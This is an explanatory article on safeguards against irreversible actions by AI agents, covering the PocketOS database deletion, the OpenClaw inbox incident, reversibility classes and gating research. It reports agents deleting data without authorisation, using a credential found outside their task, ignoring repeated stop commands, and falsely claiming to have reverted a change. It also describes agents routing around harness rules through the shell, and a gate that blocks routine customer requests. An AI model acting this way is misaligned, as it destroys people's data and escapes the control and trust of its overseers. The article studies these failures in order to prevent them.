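# Safeguards for Irreversible Actions by AI Agents

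## What happens when an AI agent destroys something it should not?

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools in a loop, with little or no human input between steps. Programmers use agents to write and repair software, change databases and manage rented servers, and some companies let agents send messages and move money. Much of this work happens on live systems, where a mistake can remove files or records that people depend on. Safeguards for irreversible actions keep such mistakes from causing permanent loss. They deal mainly with accidents during ordinary work rather than attacks.

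The operator is the person or organisation that runs the agent and decides what it is allowed to access. The model produces only text, some of which is tool calls, or requests to run a command, query a database or use an outside service. The software around the model, known as the harness, passes each request to the real system and returns the result, and the model then produces its next tool call. Because the requests go through the harness, it can also block them.

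A destructive action removes or overwrites something, even if it can be recovered. Moving a document to the recycle bin is destructive but reversible. An irreversible action has effects that the operator cannot undo or compensate for with the means available. Emailing a confidential document to the wrong person is irreversible but not destructive, because the document still exists but the sender cannot make the recipient forget it. Deleting the only copy of a database is both. Reversibility comes in degrees and depends a good deal on what copies exist and who can access them, as a much-discussed accident in the spring of 2026 showed.

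### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS is a small company whose software car-rental businesses use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. In April 2026, an AI agent working on something else destroyed its production database, the live database that held its customers' records. The fullest account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, a post on X by the company's founder, Jer Crane. The agent ran in Cursor, a widely used programming tool, and used Claude Opus 4.6, which Crane calls Anthropic's flagship model. He stresses this because the obvious reply is that PocketOS should have paid for a better model.

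The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for trying out changes, when it found that the login details in one place did not match those in another. It tried to fix this by deleting a volume, a block of disk storage that PocketOS rented from the cloud provider Railway, though nobody had asked it to delete anything. The deletion required an API token, a string of characters that works as a password when one program sends requests to another. The agent searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains, and did not know that it also carried authority over everything else in the account.

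The agent then sent Railway one web request with the instruction "volumeDelete" and the identifier of a volume that held production data. Railway's API, the interface programs use to send it commands, ran the deletion immediately. Crane says this took nine seconds. Someone deleting the volume through Railway's web dashboard would have had 48 hours to undo it.

The backups appeared to be gone too. Crane says that Railway stored a volume's backups in the volume itself and that, according to its documentation, wiping a volume deletes them all. The newest copy he could use was three months old. He reached Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, but more than 30 hours later the company still could not tell him whether recovery was possible. By then it was Saturday, and customers were arriving to collect rental cars from businesses that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day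 helping those businesses rebuild the bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

Railway's account differs on some points. Mahmoud Abdelwahab wrote in a post on the company's blog, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, that Railway also keeps "disaster backups" at another site for every customer. The deletion had spread to the backup entries and made the backups "look unavailable" on screen. Crane had complained that Railway offered no way to limit what a token could do. Abdelwahab answered that tokens limited to one project or one environment did exist, but conceded that the steps for creating a token did not make it obvious which kind to pick, so the easiest path gave more access than the work needed. Both accounts are compatible with the main point that a token made for a minor chore could delete production data and its owner was not warned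 that it could.

Reports disagree about the date of the deletion. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, an ABC News story, calls Sunday the day after the incident, which would put the deletion on Saturday 25 April. Crane's post is dated that Saturday, but it places the deletion on the previous afternoon. The post also mentions a Friday and describes 23 April as the day before the deletion. The deletion therefore took place on Friday 24 April 2026.

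The "30-hour outage" in many reports also needs care, because thirty hours is how much time had passed when Crane wrote. By then his customers were already working again from the old backup, with three months of records missing. The current data came back later. Leib reports that Crane announced the recovery on Sunday 26 April, while Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reproduces an announcement dated the 27th. Time zones could explain the difference. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports a two-day wait. Railway's chief executive told ABC News that his staff needed only 30 minutes once he and Crane were in contact.

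Abdelwahab wrote that the customer had "all their data", and Crane confirmed the recovery without listing any gaps. The evidence for a full recovery comes from the two companies involved, but they had been quarrelling in public two days earlier and had no obvious reason to agree on a falsehood. Early coverage is now out of date. Jacobs (2026), in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*, described the missing three months as a permanent loss, and an automatically generated summary in the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* still lists "significant data loss".

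PocketOS was still lucky. Another Railway customer had lost a volume on 13 April. A Railway employee told that customer in the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026) that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour window applied only to deletions through the dashboard.

Crane also asked the agent why it had deleted the database, and he published its answer, which he called a confession. The answer goes through the rules the agent had received and ends with "I violated every principle I was given". A language model answers a question about its own past behaviour as it answers any other question, by generating text that fits the conversation so far. This conversation contained the rules, the deletion and a question from a man who had just lost his database, so a list of broken rules fits it well. The list may be accurate, but nothing ties it to the process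 that produced the deletion. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds”* advised "a grain of salt" for this reason. Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* (2026) read too much into the answer by taking it to mean that the agent "knew" it was in the wrong.

The agent's statement that it had not opened Railway's documentation beforehand could be checked against the log of tool calls. No similar record supports its claim that it guessed the deletion would affect only staging. The only rule the agent's answer quotes in full forbids destructive git commands (git is a program that tracks versions of code). Deleting a storage volume is not a git command, so the agent did not break that rule as written, even if it was meant more broadly.

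### Where a safeguard would have stepped in

A gate holds a proposed action until a rule, a program or a person lets it through. At PocketOS, a gate would have acted after the model wrote the deletion request and before Railway carried it out. Cursor could have held the request on Crane's machine, or Railway could have held it on arrival. Crane wanted Railway to hold it and require a confirmation that an agent cannot supply by itself, such as a reply to a text message. A token limited to staging would have worked as a simple gate, because Railway would have refused the request. The rules in the model's instructions were not a gate, because nothing stopped the action when the model failed to follow them.

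A state check reads the real system before an action to confirm that the action's assumptions are true. Deleting the volume could have been harmless only if production did not depend on it. Querying which environment and running services used the volume would have tested this seconds before the call, with very little effort.

A restore point is a saved earlier state that the operator can put back, but someone has to create it before the damage occurs. PocketOS could reach a stale one by itself, but not the good one at Railway's other site. During those two days, only Railway could reverse the deletion. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026), a product notice of 1 May, cites the incident as the reason for extending the dashboard's 48-hour undo window to the API, so the same request can now be undone within that time.

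The independent check comes last. It tests the outcome using evidence the agent did not write or select. At PocketOS, this might have been a small program, out of the agent's reach, that queried the production database every minute and raised an alarm if it got no response. It would have helped little there because Crane noticed so quickly. It would have helped more in an incident that *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) retells from a user's report. A developer told an agent to add new code and leave the existing code alone, but the agent changed a configuration file and the system failed to start. When the developer objected, the agent replied that it had reverted the change and that a comparison of versions showed no differences. The change was still there, and anyone who ran the comparison without the agent would have seen it.

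### How common is such harm?

Similar cases have followed PocketOS, including with newer models. In July, Antipov (2026) reported in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* that Claude Opus 5 had mistaken a developer's production database for the test one and destroyed it, and that backups saved only part of the data. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent with access to a production server that reportedly wiped a finished season, leaving the programme unable to air. These reports establish that the harm occurs. Two larger collections of evidence address how often it occurs, and at first they appear to contradict each other.

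Al Hasan and Biswas collected 16,586 issues, the public tickets in which users report bugs or ask for features, from 13 GitHub repositories for AI coding tools and models such as Claude Code and Code Llama. Three language models voted on which issues concerned safety, which left 789. The lead author and two annotators read those by hand, removed setup errors, disguised feature requests and bugs without operational consequences, and confirmed 547 incidents, all of which arose in ordinary use.

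Al Hasan and Biswas rated 326 of the 547 incidents, about 60%, as high or critical in severity. They counted 170 incidents with data loss and 134 with "destructive operations", which they define as unauthorised commands that permanently delete data or code. These figures overlap because one incident can carry several labels. Critical, the top level of their five-point scale, means immediate, irreversible harm, while high means severe harm that people can still repair with a lot of manual work. The 326 therefore include both permanent and repairable losses. Their examples of critical harm also go beyond lost data. One is the deletion of some 3,000 lines of working code, and another is a $2,400 bill for cloud services that an agent had set up far too large for the job.

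Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, started from everyday use instead. They collected logs of 20,574 working sessions between developers and coding agents, in 1,639 repositories. Most came from SpecStory, a tool that saves chat histories as files, which some developers then publish along with their code. The rest came from developers who had agreed to public logging through another tool. A language model, GPT-5.4, searched each session for episodes of misalignment, which the authors define as a breakdown between developer and agent that shows in the log because the developer objects or corrects. A second pass by the same model discarded almost half of the candidates as unsupported and left 16,118 episodes. When two experts read a random 200 of these, they judged 93% to be genuine. The model also sorted the episodes by the damage they did:

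| Outcome of the episode | Share of 16,118 episodes |
|---|---|
| No damage | 0.08% |
| Cost in effort or trust only | 90.50% |
| Damage to a system, easily reversed | 8.44% |
| Damage to a system, hard to reverse | 0.07% |
| Not observable from the log | 0.91% |

Eleven episodes fall in the hard-to-reverse row. In one, a developer wanted help with passwordless login, and the agent repeatedly edited the configuration of the service that held the user accounts. According to the developer, this destroyed existing user data, and a later change would have deleted the accounts again. Other agents in this group finalised a release without permission, or rewrote a project's history and deleted uncommitted work. In five of the eleven episodes, the damage occurred outside the project, such as in external services, whereas the easily reversed damage was mostly to the code.

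About 60% of incidents are grave in one study, while well under 1% of episodes are hard to reverse in the other. Most of this gap comes from how the samples were collected. People seldom open a public ticket over a small annoyance, and no human read the tickets that the three models wrongly voted down. The session logs include small annoyances, but they come from early adopters willing to work in public. They leave out private and internal company projects, which probably hold most production databases. They also miss any harm that the developer dealt with outside the chat. If someone sees a table vanish, closes the window and restores a backup, the log contains no objection for the model to detect.

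Neither study yields a rate of harm per action. Calculating one would require knowing how many actions agents took, or better, how many destructive ones they attempted, and how many of those did damage. Of the 16,586 tickets, 547 (3.3%) describe a safety failure, but nobody knows how many sessions the tickets came from. The 90.5% is a share of breakdowns, so it leaves out all the work in which nothing went wrong. Even a rate per session would be very different from a rate per action, since Tang and colleagues cite earlier work that counted more than 355,000 tool calls in 6,000 sessions, or about 60 in each.

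The severity labels in the session study are also its weakest part. Two researchers labelled 100 random episodes and agreed on severity 71% of the time. GPT-5.4 matched the labels they settled on after discussion in 64% of cases, with a confidence interval from 54% to 73%. At the reported frequency, a random sample of 100 would most likely contain no hard-to-reverse episodes, so this test provides almost no evidence of accuracy on the category that matters most here. The study also reports that hard-to-reverse damage stayed below 2% when a second model, Claude Opus 4.8, labelled 500 sessions. That is somewhat reassuring, but 2% would be nearly thirty times the figure in the table. Reversibility is also hard to judge from a chat log. Someone who labelled the PocketOS session on the Saturday would have called the damage hard to reverse, but Railway had reversed it by the Monday.

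The finding that most breakdowns led only to wasted effort and lost trust probably holds despite possible labeling errors, which would have to be very lopsided to overturn it. But it doesn't mean that agents seldom do things that could cause lasting damage, and Tang and colleagues warn against reading their figures as evidence that agents are safe. Of the 1,504 episodes with a logged resolution, 91.49% were resolved only after the developer pushed back, and agents corrected themselves in 2.99%. The low damage figures therefore come from sessions in which a person was there to object. Damaging episodes reached outside systems in 7.82% of cases in command-line sessions, where developers tend to hand over larger tasks, compared with 1.60% in code editors, where people follow the work more closely.

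## Which actions cannot be undone?

PocketOS could not reverse its deletion on its own, but a customer in the same position could do so after Railway's change in May. Whether an operator can reverse an action depends on what someone saved beforehand, who has the authority to restore it, how long recovery stays possible, and who has already seen or acted on the change. A list of dangerous commands is therefore only a rough guide to which actions cannot be undone.

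### The definition from planning theory

Automated planning is the branch of AI that searches for sequences of actions leading from a starting state to a goal. In this field, a state is the set of facts that are true at a given moment. An action has preconditions, the facts that must hold before it can run, and effects, which add some facts and remove others. If an action *a* can run in state *s*, planners write *a*[*s*] for the state that results. The action is reversible in *s* if some sequence of actions π leads back to *s*:

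π[*a*[*s*]] = *s*

Loading a package onto a truck is reversible, for example, because unloading it at the same place puts everything back as it was.

An action counts as reversible if some sequence of actions would restore the earlier state, even if nobody knows that sequence. For example, if an agent overwrites a product's price in a database, writing the old price back would undo the change, so the action is reversible even if no one kept a record of the old price. Planners also use a stricter notion, uniform reversibility, in which one fixed sequence must undo the action from every starting state under consideration. Overwriting a price fails this test because the database ends up in the same state whether the old price was $10 or $20, and no fixed sequence can restore the correct price in both cases.

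An action is uniformly reversible in all possible states only if its preconditions already fix every fact that the action and its undo steps touch. *On Action Reversibility in Lifted Planning* (Morak, Chrpa and colleagues, 2026) extends this result from concrete actions to action schemas, which are templates such as "load a package onto a truck" with blanks for the package, the truck and the place. A schema is roughly like an agent's tool, and its concrete actions are like individual calls to that tool. A schema is reversible under a given condition only if every concrete action made from it is, so a single irreversible combination of arguments disqualifies the whole tool. Morak and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can decide in every case whether a schema is reversible if the condition may be any first-order formula. An algorithm can decide this for a fixed, finite set of objects,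 but the memory it needs can grow exponentially.

Undo steps can also go wrong. *Weak and Strong Reversibility of Non-deterministic Actions* (Med, Chrpa and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of airing a room by opening its door and window. Closing the window afterwards may break it, so returning to the earlier state is possible but not guaranteed. The paper calls this weak reversibility, and strong reversibility requires a guarantee. A new tool can make the return certain. If the tool can close the window safely once the door is shut, anyone who started with both closed can get back by closing the door first and then the window.

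Because the definition only compares states, it leaves out much of what an operator cares about. An undo that takes three weeks and costs $10,000 counts the same as one that is instant and free. The definition sets no deadline, although real backups expire. Restoring the original state also means removing other people's later work. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) found that if an agent creates a database table and a colleague adds a row, deleting the table restores the starting state but destroys the row. Unless the model of the world includes what people know, the definition also ignores disclosure, and taking a leaked document off a public website would count as a complete undo.

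Whether an action can be undone also depends on which properties of the earlier state must be restored. *Supporting Undoability in System Operations* (Weber, Wada and colleagues, 2013) describes this problem in an attempt to build an undo feature for Amazon's cloud. A virtual machine (a rented computer that exists only as software) may have a different network address after it is stopped and restarted, and a deleted disk has a new creation time when it is recreated. The paper's solution is to let administrators list the properties that an undo must restore. Someone who changes the number of web servers can usually ignore creation times, but a changed address could stop a program from connecting to the machine.

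### The Reversibility Classes

Waghmare and Sufi try to include authority, cost and disclosure in the definition with five Reversibility Classes, labels that a program can read before it allows a tool call. They also compiled a registry that assigns a class to each of several hundred real tools. A class describes the effects of a call that works as requested, so it does not cover malfunctions. A call with several effects gets the class of the most serious one.

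| Class | Criterion | Example from the registry |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing outside the agent changes | Listing the code changes that are ready to go into a project's history |
| R1, restorable | The earlier state is on record, whoever is responsible can write it back, and no outsider has seen the change | Saving those changes to the history with git |
| R2, compensable | A known further action leads to an acceptable equivalent at a limited cost | Creating a database table |
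| R3, hard to recover | Recovery takes a person, an outside process or unlimited effort; the class also covers changes to access, passwords and availability | Closing a browser tab |
| R4, irreversible | Disclosure, permanent destruction, or another effect that nobody can recall or compensate for | Running a database command that changes stored data |

Exact restoration, the standard for R1, has three requirements. Someone must have recorded the full earlier state, either in a version history or in a copy made before the action. Whoever is responsible for the action must already be able to write that state back without another person's help. No outsider must have seen, received or acted on the changed state. A log of every old value meets the first requirement, but whoever is responsible may still lack permission to write the values back. By these criteria, the PocketOS deletion was R3 for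 Crane because he needed Railway to restore the good copy.

R2 allows a limited difference between the old state and the new one, if whoever is responsible accepts it. For example, deleting a newly created table in SQLite, a small database system, can leave an empty bookkeeping table behind. Waghmare and Sufi warn that having a refund or delete command does not by itself put an action in R2, because the action may have other consequences that the command does not undo.

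Waghmare and Sufi always class deliberately sending content to outsiders as R4, even if the sender can delete the message later, and an operator cannot lower that class by declaring an exception. Notifications sent as a by-product of another action do not affect its class. For example, if an agent moves a meeting in a shared calendar and the software emails all the guests, the class depends only on whether the agent can restore the calendar entry. This keeps many routine edits out of R4, but the guests may change their plans before the agent restores the entry. Waghmare and Sufi acknowledge that someone who counts such notifications could reasonably choose a higher class.

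### One tool, several classes

Arguments are the details that an agent fills in for each call, such as a file name or a search term, and they can change a tool's class. The file-editing tool in the registry can preview an edit without changing the file, which is R0. The same call without the preview option alters the file, and if nobody has saved the old contents, the call is R4. It can drop to R1 if the file is private and the harness confirms beforehand that it has saved a copy. The classifier, the program that looks up the class, checks only for this confirmation. It does not make the copy or test whether the copy is complete, so the R1 label is reliable only if the operator's own arrangements for saving copies work.

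Rules that look for suspicious words do not work well here. In SQL, the language of most databases, commands that read data normally begin with SELECT, but a SELECT command can also call a function that changes data. The browser tool browser_find seems safe because it searches a web page for text, but an optional argument makes it write the results to a file. An AI assistant that proposed classes for the study missed this option and suggested class R0 for the tool.

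Waghmare and Sufi start each tool at the class of its broadest effect and lower the class only when a call matches a narrow form described in advance. They have 58 such rules for 40 tools, and they treat any tool without an entry as R4. The software put all 738 test cases in the expected class, but the expected answers came from the same rules, so the test shows that the software follows the rules but not that the rules are right.

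Even a request's complete set of arguments may not be enough to determine whether the action can be undone. The volume identifier in the PocketOS request, for example, did not indicate what depended on that volume.

### How reliable are the labels?

The registry covers 536 tools from 20 servers that follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside tools. A server here is a program that offers a group of related tools. Of the 536 tools, 333 (62%) are R0, and of the 203 that change something, 115 are R4. The share of R4 tools is high partly because of the cautious starting point. All the labels are drafts that Waghmare and Sufi wrote with AI assistance.

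Tool makers can already attach hints to their MCP tools that indicate whether a tool only reads, whether it may destroy something, and whether it interacts with an "open world" of outside systems. The MCP specification warns operators not to trust hints from sources they don't trust. To compare the hints with the registry, Waghmare and Sufi converted them into classes. Read-only tools became R0, other open-world tools R4, and the rest R3 if destructive and R1 if not. Of the 481 tools with usable hints, 118 (24.5%) had a different class in the registry.

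The hints led to a higher class than the registry's in 85 cases and a lower one in 33. In 81 of the 85, the conversion produced R4, the class it gives any open-world tool that does more than read. Many of the mismatches therefore reflect a crude conversion rather than wrong hints from the tool makers. No combination of hints produces R2, so all 13 comparable R2 tools were bound to differ. The most worrying cases for an operator are ten tools that have read-only hints but that the registry puts in R4. If the registry is right about them, a harness that relied on the hints would treat an irreversible action as harmless and let it through.

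It is hard to tell how often the registry is right. Sufi reviewed 150 of its entries and rated 148, leaving two payment tools unrated because he did not have enough evidence about how they worked. His ratings matched the registry's for only 75 entries (50.7%), and were higher for 67 and lower for six.

Waghmare and Sufi are right not to treat the 50.7% as an accuracy figure. They had no set of correct answers to compare with. Sufi, a co-author of the study, approved AI-proposed classes in batches for 139 of the tools, and some of those proposals were wrong, as with browser_find. The ratings were also based on different assumptions about whether outsiders would notice a change, who could carry out the recovery, and whether a possible failure should count. The sample is unrepresentative because it includes every R1 and R2 tool in the registry but only about a tenth of the R0 tools.

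Most of the disagreement was over the three middle classes. The review matched the registry for 58 of the 68 tools in R0 or R4, but for only 17 of the 80 tools in R1, R2 or R3. It left just one of the 31 R1 tools in R1. Under the policy that Waghmare and Sufi suggest, an agent may use an R1 tool to change something first and tell people afterwards, so a wrong R1 label could cause harm. Given how the review worked, agreement on R0 and R4 is weak evidence that those labels are sound, but the middle classes clearly need firmer definitions.

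### Closing a browser tab

Closing a tab shows why those middle classes are difficult. The registry puts it in R3, while the review put closing the browser in R4. Waghmare and Sufi tested what happens to an unfinished draft when someone closes its tab. They built a simple web form in several versions, entered text, closed the tab, and then tried to get the text back in Chromium 158, Firefox 160 and Safari 18.5. They used two drafts for each version and repeated every trial. When they reopened the closed tab with the browser's own restore function, Chromium and Firefox gave identical results, but Safari did not:

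| How the page kept the draft | Chromium and Firefox | Safari |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text box, not saved | Full draft | Empty |
| Plain text box, saved for the current session only | Full draft | Empty |
| Plain text box, saved on the computer at every change | Full draft | Full draft |
| Plain text box, saved on the computer after the first edit only | Full draft | First edit only |
| Editor with formatting, not saved | Empty | Empty |

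Recovery also depended on how the testers reopened the page. When they typed its address into a new tab, no browser recovered the full draft unless the page had saved every change on the computer. An agent that closes a Firefox tab with unsaved text in a plain text box may therefore recover all of it with the restore function, but none of it by visiting the page again.

The gap between Safari and the other two browsers may be partly due to differences in how they were tested. Waghmare and Sufi operated Safari through its normal desktop window but ran the other two automatically, without a visible window. They tested only simple pages of their own, while many real websites also save drafts on a server. Text may also still be recoverable even if the box was empty after two attempts. But the experiment shows that no single class is right for every closed tab.

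### Searching for a way back

Software can also look for an undo sequence shortly before an action runs, using the current state of the system. Weber and colleagues did this for cloud administrators in 2013. They described each of Amazon's commands by its preconditions and effects, then used a planning program to search for a sequence of commands that would restore a saved checkpoint. If it found none, the software could warn the administrator and explain why. For commands that could not be undone, such as deleting a disk, they substituted a "pseudo-delete" that took effect only when the administrator confirmed the whole set of changes.

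They proposed running this check either in advance or just before a command runs. The advance check covers every situation that could arise. For 35 actions, this meant 1,330 planning problems, which an ordinary computer solved in 11 seconds. However, it can reject a command because of a situation that never occurs in practice. The check just before a command runs covers only the actual situation, but it slows the work down because the software has to read the state of the system each time. Their earlier *Automatic Undo for Cloud Management via AI Planning* (Weber, Wada and colleagues, 2012) gives an example of why the situation matters: attaching a storage volume to a running machine is easy, but detaching it while the machine runs may cause problems.

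*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to language-model agents. It is a gate that searches for a recovery sequence before each tool call that would change something. The search uses a hand-written model of the tools, which records whether and how each tool's effects can be reversed. Before each decision, POLAR also rebuilds a description of the current state from the database and the agent's previous calls, without relying on the agent's claims. It then looks up possible undo steps, checks that their conditions hold, and gives each step a score between 0 and 1. In the formulas below, *w* is the author's confidence in the entry.

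| Entry in the model | Score | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Another tool exactly reverses the effect | *w* | None in the airline model, as rebooking a cancelled flight creates a new reservation number |
| The tool can reverse its own effect under some condition | *w* if the condition holds, otherwise 0 | Changing the bags on a reservation |
| Another call compensates at a cost | *w* × (1 − loss) | Changing flights and paying the price difference |
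| The action uses up something irreplaceable | 0 | Spending a single-use certificate |
| The action has an effect outside the system | 0 | Emailing a certificate |

A compensating step with a confidence of 0.9 and a loss of 0.05, for instance, scores 0.855. The sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, so one irreversible step reduces the sequence's score to zero. POLAR blocks the call if it finds no complete sequence or if the sequence scores below 0.80.

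Kang and colleagues tested POLAR on τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks for an airline, a shop and a telecom company. Six small and medium-sized models each attempted 150 runs per company with POLAR and 150 without. The average task score, which runs from 0 to 1, rose in eight of the 18 combinations of model and company. Four weaker models gained 0.11 to 0.18 on the airline tasks, but some of this gain comes from leaving out runs that ended in a technical error. When they compared only the runs that finished both with and without POLAR, the largest gain shrank from 0.18 to 0.14, and another fell to 0.07, which could be due to chance. The two stronger models mostly did worse with POLAR. On the shop's tasks, gpt-oss-120B's score fell from 0.455 to 0.213.

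These losses probably come from POLAR blocking what customers had asked for. Of the 1,745 decisions it blocked, 910 had no recovery sequence and 833 involved an outside effect. In the shop, it often stopped agents from making routine returns and exchanges of delivered goods. Nobody classified the blocked calls as harmful or harmless, so the number of accidents POLAR prevented is unknown.

It is also unclear whether the search contributed to the gains. In a test with one of the weaker models on the airline tasks, Kang and colleagues allowed POLAR to use only exact inverses. The airline model contains none, so POLAR blocked nearly every change. The score still rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full version. An agent that often makes wrong bookings may score better when it makes fewer bookings.

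POLAR blocks a harmless call if its hand-written model omits a valid undo step. Omitting an irreversible effect is more dangerous, because POLAR may then approve a call that cannot be undone. For example, a tool might change a reservation and also send the passenger's details to another company. If the model contains only the reservation change and a way to reverse it, POLAR will approve the call. Nothing later in the process would catch the mistake, because POLAR does not simulate the action's full result or run the undo sequence to check that it works. Kang and colleagues tried 58 variations of the cost estimates, and the score changed by at most 0.053 from the main setting, but this does not test whether the model's entries are correct.

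Declared and searched classes both depend on someone's description of what the tools do. If a software update makes a tool start emailing customers, both can be wrong until someone edits the description. A declared class can be looked up quickly, without access to the live system, and can take account of facts such as who has permission to restore a backup. But it assumes a particular setting, and the browser experiment shows how much settings can differ. A search starts from the current state, can combine several undo steps, and produces a plan that a person can inspect before the action runs. However, searching requires someone to write a detailed model for each new set of tools. POLAR's models cover three simulated companies, while the registry covers 536 real tools in less detail.

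Waghmare and Sufi point out that operators could combine the registry with a search for ways to undo an action, though they have not tried it. The registry could set the firm limits, such as R4 for any deliberate disclosure, and the search could cover tools in the middle classes, where the review and the registry disagreed most.

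## Which actions should wait for approval, and where should the stop be enforced?

Waghmare and Sufi suggest an approval policy for their classes. An agent may carry out R0 actions freely, and R1 actions if it reports them afterwards. R2 actions need approval or a pre-approved budget, and each R3 action needs its own approval. An agent should never carry out an R4 action without explicit authorisation. This policy depends only on how hard an action is to undo. An operator must also consider how likely the action is to be a mistake, how much harm it could do, and whether the person who receives the request would notice the mistake.

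### When asking is worth the cost

A simple inequality combines these considerations. An action should wait for approval when

*p* × *L* × (1 − *r*) × *d* > *c*

Here *p* is the chance that the action is wrong, *L* is the loss if it is, *r* is the share of that loss the operator can recover, *d* is the chance that the reviewer catches the error, and *c* is the cost of asking. Without a gate, the expected loss is *p* × *L* × (1 − *r*). A reviewer prevents a share *d* of that loss on average, so the left-hand side is the expected loss that an approval request prevents.

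Suppose an agent wants to delete a storage volume, and there is a 0.5% chance that it has picked the wrong one. Losing the wrong volume would cost $200,000, and a request takes up $5 of someone's time. These figures are illustrative, not measurements:

| Situation | *r* | *d* | Benefit of asking | Worth $5? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No way to restore the volume | 0 | 0.6 | $600 | Yes |
| A backup recovers 99% of the loss | 0.99 | 0.6 | $6 | Barely |
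| Same backup, less attentive reviewer | 0.99 | 0.3 | $3 | No |

In the first case, asking is worthwhile unless the chance of a mistake is below about 1 in 24,000, so the operator doesn't need a good estimate of *p*. That helps because nobody has measured how often agents' destructive actions go wrong. In the second case, a small change in any of the estimates reverses the answer. The recoverable share matters most here, and it is easy to overestimate. An operator who assumes 0.99 when the backup is useless may skip a check worth $600 to save $5.

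In the inequality, a 1-in-200 chance of losing $200,000 counts the same as a certain loss of $1,000. A small company that could not survive the larger loss should therefore enter a higher figure for *L*. The cost of asking should also include the delay and any good actions the reviewer refuses.

Sorting actions by reversibility does not necessarily reduce the number of approval requests. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 1,209 harmless runs that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older model, had completed in simulated workplaces, and counted how often different policies would have stopped it. A simple rule that allowed reading and stopped every change would have produced 1,895 requests, while the Reversibility Classes would have produced 1,904, or about 1.6 per run. This version of the classes included a guard that, once the agent has read something, also stops calls that could send data out, unless the operator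 has approved the destination.

The classes avoided so few requests because few changes in these runs qualified as R1. Copying private files before appending to them removed only one request. A rule that stopped only high-severity actions needed 1,087 requests, 43% fewer than the simple rule, but the replay cannot show what harm the skipped requests would have prevented. The replay involved no real users, and a refusal might have changed what the agent did next. An operator who wants fewer requests will probably have to make more actions restorable or accept more risk.

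### Four places for a gate

An operator can put the stop in the agent's instructions, in the harness, in the credential the agent uses, or in the service that carries out the request. If the agent misunderstands its task, each leaves it different ways to cause damage:

| Where the stop sits | What a mistaken agent can still do | Common way it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt | Anything its tools and credentials allow | The model ignores the instruction or no longer has it |
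| Rule in the harness | Get the same result with a command the rule does not cover | The rule checks the command's wording, or the user has turned it off |
| Permissions of the credential | Destroy anything the credential covers | A more powerful credential is within reach |
| Service that executes the call | Cause damage by a route the service does not protect | The agent can switch the protection off, or nobody notices before a delay runs out |

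*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. "YOLO mode" is a nickname for letting an agent run without approval requests. In 56 of the reports, the model did not follow an explicit instruction. It ignored the instruction in 38 reports, and the instruction had dropped out of the conversation in 28, with some reports counted under both. These reports show how gates fail, but the counts don't measure how often, because people report failures more readily than successes.

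### The OpenClaw inbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta, lost control of an agent that was sorting her email. The agent ran in OpenClaw, a program on her Mac mini that she could message from her phone. She had asked it to suggest which emails to archive or delete and told it "don't action until I tell you to", but it began deleting them anyway. A screenshot that Willison (2026) described shows her asking at 6:00 pm what it was doing, then telling it to stop at 6:01, 6:02 and 6:03 while it kept issuing commands. She had to run to the computer to stop it. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) reports that the agent deleted hundreds of emails.

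Yue blamed compaction. A model can only take in a limited amount of text at once, so when a conversation grows too long, the harness replaces older parts with a summary. She said the instruction had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and the summary left out the instruction. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her saying that she had earlier deleted every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's files, but might have missed one.

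Compaction is consistent with the 28 reports of lost instructions, but nobody appears to have checked it against the program's logs. It also cannot explain why the agent ignored her later messages, which were the newest text in the conversation. The harness may not have passed them to the model while commands were running, or the model may have received them and carried on. In either case, the instruction was the only thing stopping the agent from deleting emails. If OpenClaw had held deletions until she pressed a button, or had been given read-only access to the account, it could not have deleted emails without her approval, even after losing the instruction.

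### Rules in the harness

A rule in the harness still applies after compaction, but the agent may find a way around it. Harnesses often have built-in tools for reading, editing and deleting files, with rules about which files each tool may access. They also have a shell tool, which runs almost any command. In 77 of the reports that Zhong and colleagues studied, the rules on built-in tools did not cover what the agent could do through the shell. For example, an agent blocked from using the built-in delete tool may run the shell command `rm` instead.

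An agent can do this without intending to evade the rule. According to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, agents are designed to look for another path when someone denies a request. An agent that has wrongly concluded that a folder is in the way may treat the refusal as one more obstacle.

Harnesses therefore also search shell commands for dangerous wording. Zhong and colleagues found 52 reports in which such filters failed because they checked the command's text rather than its effect. A filter that blocks `rm` misses Python's deletion functions, and a harmless-looking command can write files with certain arguments.

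A sandbox limits the files a command can reach, however the command is worded. But sandboxes also block legitimate work, such as running tests. Some harnesses then offer to rerun the blocked command outside the sandbox, and repeated offers encourage people to turn the sandbox off. Even inside the sandbox, the agent can delete any project file it is allowed to change.

### Credentials and the services behind them

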